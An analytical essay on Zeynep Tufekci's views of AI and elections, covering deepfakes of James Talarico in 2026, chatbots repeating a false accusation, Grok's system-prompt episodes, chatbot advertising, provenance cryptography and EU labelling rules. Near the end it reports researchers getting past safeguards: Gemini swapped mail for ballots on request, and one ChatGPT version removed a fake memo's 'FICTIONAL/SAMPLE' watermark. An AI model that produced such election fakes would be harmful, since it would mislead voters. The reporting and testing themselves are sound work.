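Some AI videos may not be meant to win over voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, partly from Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, that they mostly spread among online influencers who already support the candidate. That can bring in donations and followers without adding many votes in the city. If so, Tufekci is right about who wants such material.

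The increase extended beyond the United States. EDMO reports that Hungary's Fidesz party used AI-driven disinformation in the 2026 election to a degree that no other EU country had yet experienced.

### The deepfakes of James Talarico

James Talarico, a Democratic state representative in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the 2026 midterms. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, released an AI-generated ad described in Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). In the video, which Talarico never filmed, he appears to stand before a Texas flag and say, "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." He then seems to admire the remark, adding, "So true. So true."

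PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking Talarico over several days. In one, he appears to proclaim that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. The ads showed conservative voters a version of Talarico they were already inclined to dislike, and a crude cartoon might have had the same effect.

Deepfakes may affect even people who know they are fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the emotional impact can persist even when voters recognise an ad as synthetic. Using AI in an ad can also hurt its sponsor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said distrust of AI was the one thing left and right seemed to agree on. She thought Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent,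 would probably have done better to present the quotes without AI.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man who claimed to be a former student of Talarico's falsely accused him of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, as Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

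The forgers invented a witness against Talarico, without needing to imitate him. An accusation about private conduct is harder to check than a speech in Congress, but the correction still came quickly. Lead Stories reported on 21 October, in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), that the real Zyon Lewis had said he was not the man in the video.

By then the claim had spread beyond X. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it, citing sources that didn't mention it. Brandt attributes this to a data void, which occurs when a new claim is circulating but no reliable source has addressed it yet. The AI tools drew on what was online, which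 for some hours was mostly the false claim. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this by accident.

This matters more for the argument about distribution than a more lifelike video would have. Simon and Altay expect fakes to fail partly because untrusted accounts struggle to reach people, but here a user could get the claim as an answer from Google or Microsoft. They also accept that AI content could have a stronger effect in low-information settings like this one.

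It is harder to judge how many voters saw those answers. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But search summaries also reach people who never open a chatbot. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from a search summary.

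### More use, but no proof of more effect

Talarico won, and NPR headlined its post-election report *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans, who had sponsored most of the AI ads, lost heavily up and down the ballot. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology and had much left to try.

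The election results alone can't show that the ads had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and Republicans were campaigning under a president with low approval ratings. If AI ads persuaded some voters and annoyed others, as Kreps suspected they might, the two effects could also cancel out. Measuring the ads' effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see them.

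Researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the vote also discussed a harm that would not show up in vote totals. Bode and Groome report survey data showing that election officials worried mainly about whether AI-generated election content was accurate and whether it would undermine public trust in the process. These worries are closer to Tufekci's main concern than to the fear of a stolen election.

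The midterms therefore show much more use of AI, without evidence that it changed more votes. This strengthens Tufekci's verdict, because limited use of AI can no longer explain the lack of visible damage. It supports her explanation less, because the attack ads mostly offered partisans something they already believed and general-election voters are hard to persuade anyway, so both accounts predict about the same result. Her verdict is also most likely to hold for prominent races, where opponents, reporters and fact-checkers are watching. Wesleyan's count covers ads on broadcast television, streaming and digital outlets, so it would miss a deepfake that parents passed around privately before a school board election.

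## What does she think platforms, AI companies and governments owe the public?

Tufekci warns about AI more than she proposes rules for it. She does not want AI companies to make money by keeping people talking, or governments to decide what is true. She wants engineers to build ways to prove that a recording is genuine without putting everyone under surveillance. She says much less about which laws would achieve this, who would enforce them, or what a platform should do with a reported deepfake.

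### Chatbots that earn money from attention

The AI and Society Lab at Princeton expects at least some AI companies to bring social media's engagement model to chatbots through ads, shopping recommendations, sponsored answers and affiliate links, which pay a commission when a user buys something. A few corporations would then own a machine that gives answers, advice, flattery and companionship to billions of people. Its powers of persuasion could go to "the highest bidder or strongest government".

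According to Yin, Tufekci gave a reason to expect this in her keynote: coding agents alone would not bring in enough revenue to justify the companies' valuations. She also expected people to ask chatbots for views on news, immigration and politics, with far worse results than the polarisation of the social media years. A sponsor's influence would be harder to notice in a chatbot's answer than in a news feed. A feed ranks things that other people wrote, and users can usually see who wrote them, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself and can adapt it to what a user has told it.

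Her example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up a non-existent genocide of white people in South Africa, regardless of what users had asked. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the hidden standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. In *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk’s Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, Tufekci (2025) saw a danger of concentrated power, since a single engineer might affect what millions of people believe.

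In July, Grok praised Hitler after xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. Tufekci wrote in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown* that system prompts can only nudge a language model. She also wrote that companies design chatbots to flatter users so they keep coming back.

The May episode suggests that an owner can slant a chatbot's politics with a few lines of text, while the July one suggests that the result may be quite different from what he wanted. But an advertiser or a government might not need precise control. A slight tilt across millions of conversations could be worth paying for and would be much harder to spot than Grok's outbursts. Neither episode involved advertising, so Grok illustrates Tufekci's fear of concentrated ownership better than her fear of the engagement model.

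Her lab's forecast about advertising soon came true. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid versions. It promised that ads wouldn't influence answers or appear near conversations about politics or health, and that it wouldn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. The next month Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads. OpenAI's promises cover most of what Tufekci fears, but outsiders can't easily check them, and OpenAI will have a reason to relax them if it comes to depend on ads.

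So far, chatbots mostly don't flatter users by agreeing with their false beliefs about elections. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested six chatbots with false claims from the biographies and social media feeds of election deniers. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed.

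De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni found much the same that June in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). They asked six models questions about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. No model affirmed a false or misleading claim more than 4% of the time. The models did worse on ordinary questions on topics such as registration and postal voting, where 29% of answers in English and 45% in Spanish were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or past controversies, so models may do better elsewhere.

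These results are reassuring about flattery, but only for short exchanges. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, in a fresh conversation, whereas a chatbot built to hold someone's attention would have months to influence them. Search summaries also reach far more people than chatbots for now. In surveys the researchers cite, 60% of Americans said they read the summaries and only about 10% said they got news from chatbots.

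### Why officials should not decide what is true

Tufekci's main example of why governments should not decide what is true is Senator Klobuchar's 2021 bill on health misinformation. The bill would have let the health secretary define health misinformation. It would also have narrowed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, so that courts could hold platforms liable for spreading such misinformation. Tufekci objects that scientists constantly revise their conclusions, so a claim labeled misinformation one year can later become the consensus. Later health secretaries, including Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, would also have had the power to define misinformation.

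The bill was narrower than her column suggests, covering only falsehoods that a platform's algorithm promoted during a public health emergency. But the health secretary also declares those emergencies, and so would have controlled both the definition and when it applied. Her objection is even stronger for elections, where the officials who drew up a list of falsehoods might be on the ballot.

A government can also control what people accept as true by becoming the only party whose evidence counts. Suppose a police officer and a bystander film the same arrest. The officer's camera sends its footage to an official server, which logs everyone who handles it, while the bystander has only a phone. If courts respond to deepfakes by demanding a complete log, a judge could admit the officer's video and exclude the bystander's, even though both are genuine. Tufekci thinks a world where only one source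 can claim the truth is just as bad as one where every source has an equal claim, however dubious.

She told the radiologists that she expects the public to ask for this. According to Yin's notes, her reason is that upheaval makes people want order. American courts have not moved far in that direction, since the committee on the federal rules of evidence chose in 2025 to leave the rules unchanged for the time being.

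### Regulating a technology that anyone can copy

In her February 2025 lecture at MIT, Tufekci argued against trying to restrict generative AI. She said that nuclear weapons spread even though the United States guarded the secret closely, and that a language model is much easier to copy than a bomb is to build. According to The Tech, she thought regulation was unlikely to work in the long run and wanted people to focus on handling the change.

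The nuclear comparison is less discouraging than she suggests. Eight decades after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because countries have controlled the materials and enrichment technology. Her better point is that a model is just a file, while an enrichment plant is large, expensive and hard to hide.

Ten months later she wrote in her NeurIPS abstract that countering the turmoil would take "extensive technological, regulatory, and societal effort". She probably hadn't changed her mind, because according to Yin's notes she also rejected prohibition in the keynote itself. The two positions are consistent if she wants to regulate what companies do with AI rather than who may have it. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a government can forbid sponsored answers in a popular chatbot, because the company that runs it has offices,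 bank accounts and advertisers.

That is a charitable reading, since the abstract doesn't include that distinction or mention any law, regulator or penalty. Her lab's criticism of the engagement model is similarly general. Banning political advertising in chatbots or requiring system prompts to be published would each address part of it, but the lab doesn't choose between such measures in its summary.

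### How a camera could prove that a photo is real

Tufekci is more specific about technology. In her August 2025 column, she lists several promising tools, including secure enclaves, public key cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs and distributed ledgers, but leaves explaining them for another time. These tools could be used together on a news photograph, for example.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest. The camera contains a secure enclave, a protected chip that holds a secret number called a private key and never releases it. The chip computes a hash of the picture, a short string of digits that changes if even one pixel does, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The camera's maker publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Anyone with the picture can recompute the hash and use the public key to check it against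 the signature. If somebody has altered the picture, the check fails.

It also fails if a newspaper crops the picture to remove a bystander's face. The newspaper could publish the original as well, but that would expose the bystander, and if each camera has its own key, the signature might lead the police to the photographer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. For a published crop *C*, the newspaper would prove that it knows an original picture *P*, a signature *s* and a public key *k* such that:

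- *s* is a valid signature of *P* under the key *k*;
- *k* is on the maker's list of genuine cameras;
- cropping *P* produces *C*.

A reader's software would need only the crop, the maker's list and the proof. The reader would learn that the crop came from a signed original, but not what else the original showed or which camera took it.

A distributed ledger is a record that many computers hold, so that no one can secretly rewrite it. If the photographer stored the picture's hash there on the day of the protest, the entry would show that the picture wasn't made later. It would not refute a claim that the picture was ten years old, the claim faced by the dissident in Tufekci's 2019 column. Viewers would have to trust the camera's clock to rule that out.

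These steps appeal to Tufekci mainly because none of them requires a government to vouch for the picture. In the keynote, according to Yin, she cited public key cryptography as a precedent because it first allowed strangers to communicate securely. But viewers would still have to trust the camera's maker. The maker decides which keys go on the list, and a government could order it to remove a troublesome newspaper's keys.

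A valid signature also does not show that the scene was genuine. Actors can stage an assault, and a forger can film a deepfake playing on a sharp screen. In both cases the camera correctly signs what came through its lens. A false caption under a real photo would mislead people as much as it does now.

Companies already use a simpler system, C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a signed record to a file. The record can show whether a real device captured the content or AI generated it, and how people have edited it since. *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025) covers an interview in which Bores, a New York state legislator, compared C2PA to HTTPS, the system that lets a browser check that a banking site is authentic. People learnt to distrust a bank's website without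 HTTPS, and Bores wants them to be just as sceptical of an image without a signed record.

His comparison doesn't fit witnesses well, because a bank that wants customers will get a certificate, but a bystander films with whatever phone they have. Bores accepts that creators have to attach the record and that this needs to become the default. Until it does, a politician caught on a genuine but unsigned video could point to the missing signature, and the liar's dividend would grow. Newsrooms and police forces with the right equipment would benefit first, which could create the imbalance Tufekci fears.

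### Marking the fakes instead

The European Union has chosen to mark artificial content rather than authenticate genuine content, as Tufekci's tools do. From 2 August 2026 its AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must also mark its output in machine-readable form. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that companies that sign a voluntary code agree to combine several marking methods, including digitally signed metadata.

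It is too early to judge how well companies comply. In *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), Slaughter and May expected a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* gave the proposed new deadline as 2 December 2026.

If people rely on the EU's marks to spot fakes, an unmarked fake looks genuine, whereas Tufekci's approach of relying on signatures makes genuine videos look fake when they lack one. A forger can run a copied model that adds no mark, so the EU's rule will mostly affect people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

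Mike Masnick makes a related complaint in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). To comply with the Act, Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text by making the model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Someone who knows the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage. Masnick argues that deepfakes never became the threat the law was meant to address, and that people hostile to any use of AI can now use the watermark to accuse others of cheating. The watermark shows only that AI was involved, so a writer who had Claude tidy a draft could look the same as one who had it write the whole thing.

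Masnick's objection is strong for text, because a teacher who wants proof of effort needs to know who did the thinking, and a watermark can't show that. It is weaker for video, where viewers mainly want to know whether an event happened. The record of recent elections supports his view that people exaggerated the threat, but voice-cloning fraud and sexual deepfakes of private people do real harm.

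Marks also help only if somebody can read them. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for AI detectors from thirteen companies. It found six companies' detectors and fooled all but one. California's AI Transparency Act now requires companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. Yet *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots do not look for this data. Asking a chatbot about a fake could be worse than having no detector, because people may take a wrong answer as confirmation that the image is real.

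### Companies loosen their own rules

Companies dropped some of their own rules while governments were adding new ones. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checkers with Community Notes, starting in the United States. He said Meta had tried to deal with misinformation "without becoming the arbiters of truth", but that the fact-checkers were too politically biased. Craig Silverman, a co-founder of Indicator, explained in On the Media's *Big Tech Embraced Fakeness in 2025* that Meta continued to work with fact-checkers in other countries.

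Zuckerberg's phrase resembles Tufekci's warning about authorities, but Meta's fact-checkers had far less power than Klobuchar's bill would have given the health secretary. They published their findings, and Meta decided whether to label a post.

Under Community Notes, users propose corrections, and a correction appears only if enough people with different political views rate it helpful. Tufekci thinks societies are losing something similar, a way for people who distrust each other to agree on what happened. But Silverman said Meta had invested little in the system and few people took part. On X, whose system Meta copied, users were rating fewer and fewer notes helpful.

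Meta also pays for some of the falsehoods. A man in Maine has spent about a decade posting invented quotes from celebrities and politicians, and Meta admitted him to a programme that pays according to engagement. When Silverman reported a network of foreign-run hoax pages, Meta removed almost all of them. After Meta loosened its rules, he reported more than 100 others, and it removed almost none. A better deepfake detector would not have caught the invented quotes, so this evidence supports Tufekci's focus on how companies make money.

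Google dropped the warnings it used to show when a search turned up few credible results. Such a warning might have helped in October 2026, when its AI search summary repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Google also relaxed its rules on impersonation, and OpenAI lifted its ban on photorealistic images of real people in March 2025.

The Brennan Center's tests show that by 2026 little prevented people from making election fakes. Every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried produced convincing false content. Examples included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

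Some safeguards were easy to get around. When the researchers asked the video tool Runway to show someone tampering with ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead, but Google's Gemini replaced the mail with ballots on request. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo, but a faster version removed it.

The researchers repeated the image tests on six generators in October, shortly before the midterms. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had become more careful and answered prompts about election fraud with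 cartoons. That improvement makes the title too sweeping, and Ahmed's account of the tests gives no refusal rates for each tool.

OpenAI's change shows that a company can stop its own product from making realistic election fakes without restricting anyone's access to AI. By the argument Tufekci made at MIT, a determined forger would switch to a model without such limits. But someone who wants to smear a school board candidate and has only a free chatbot might give up.
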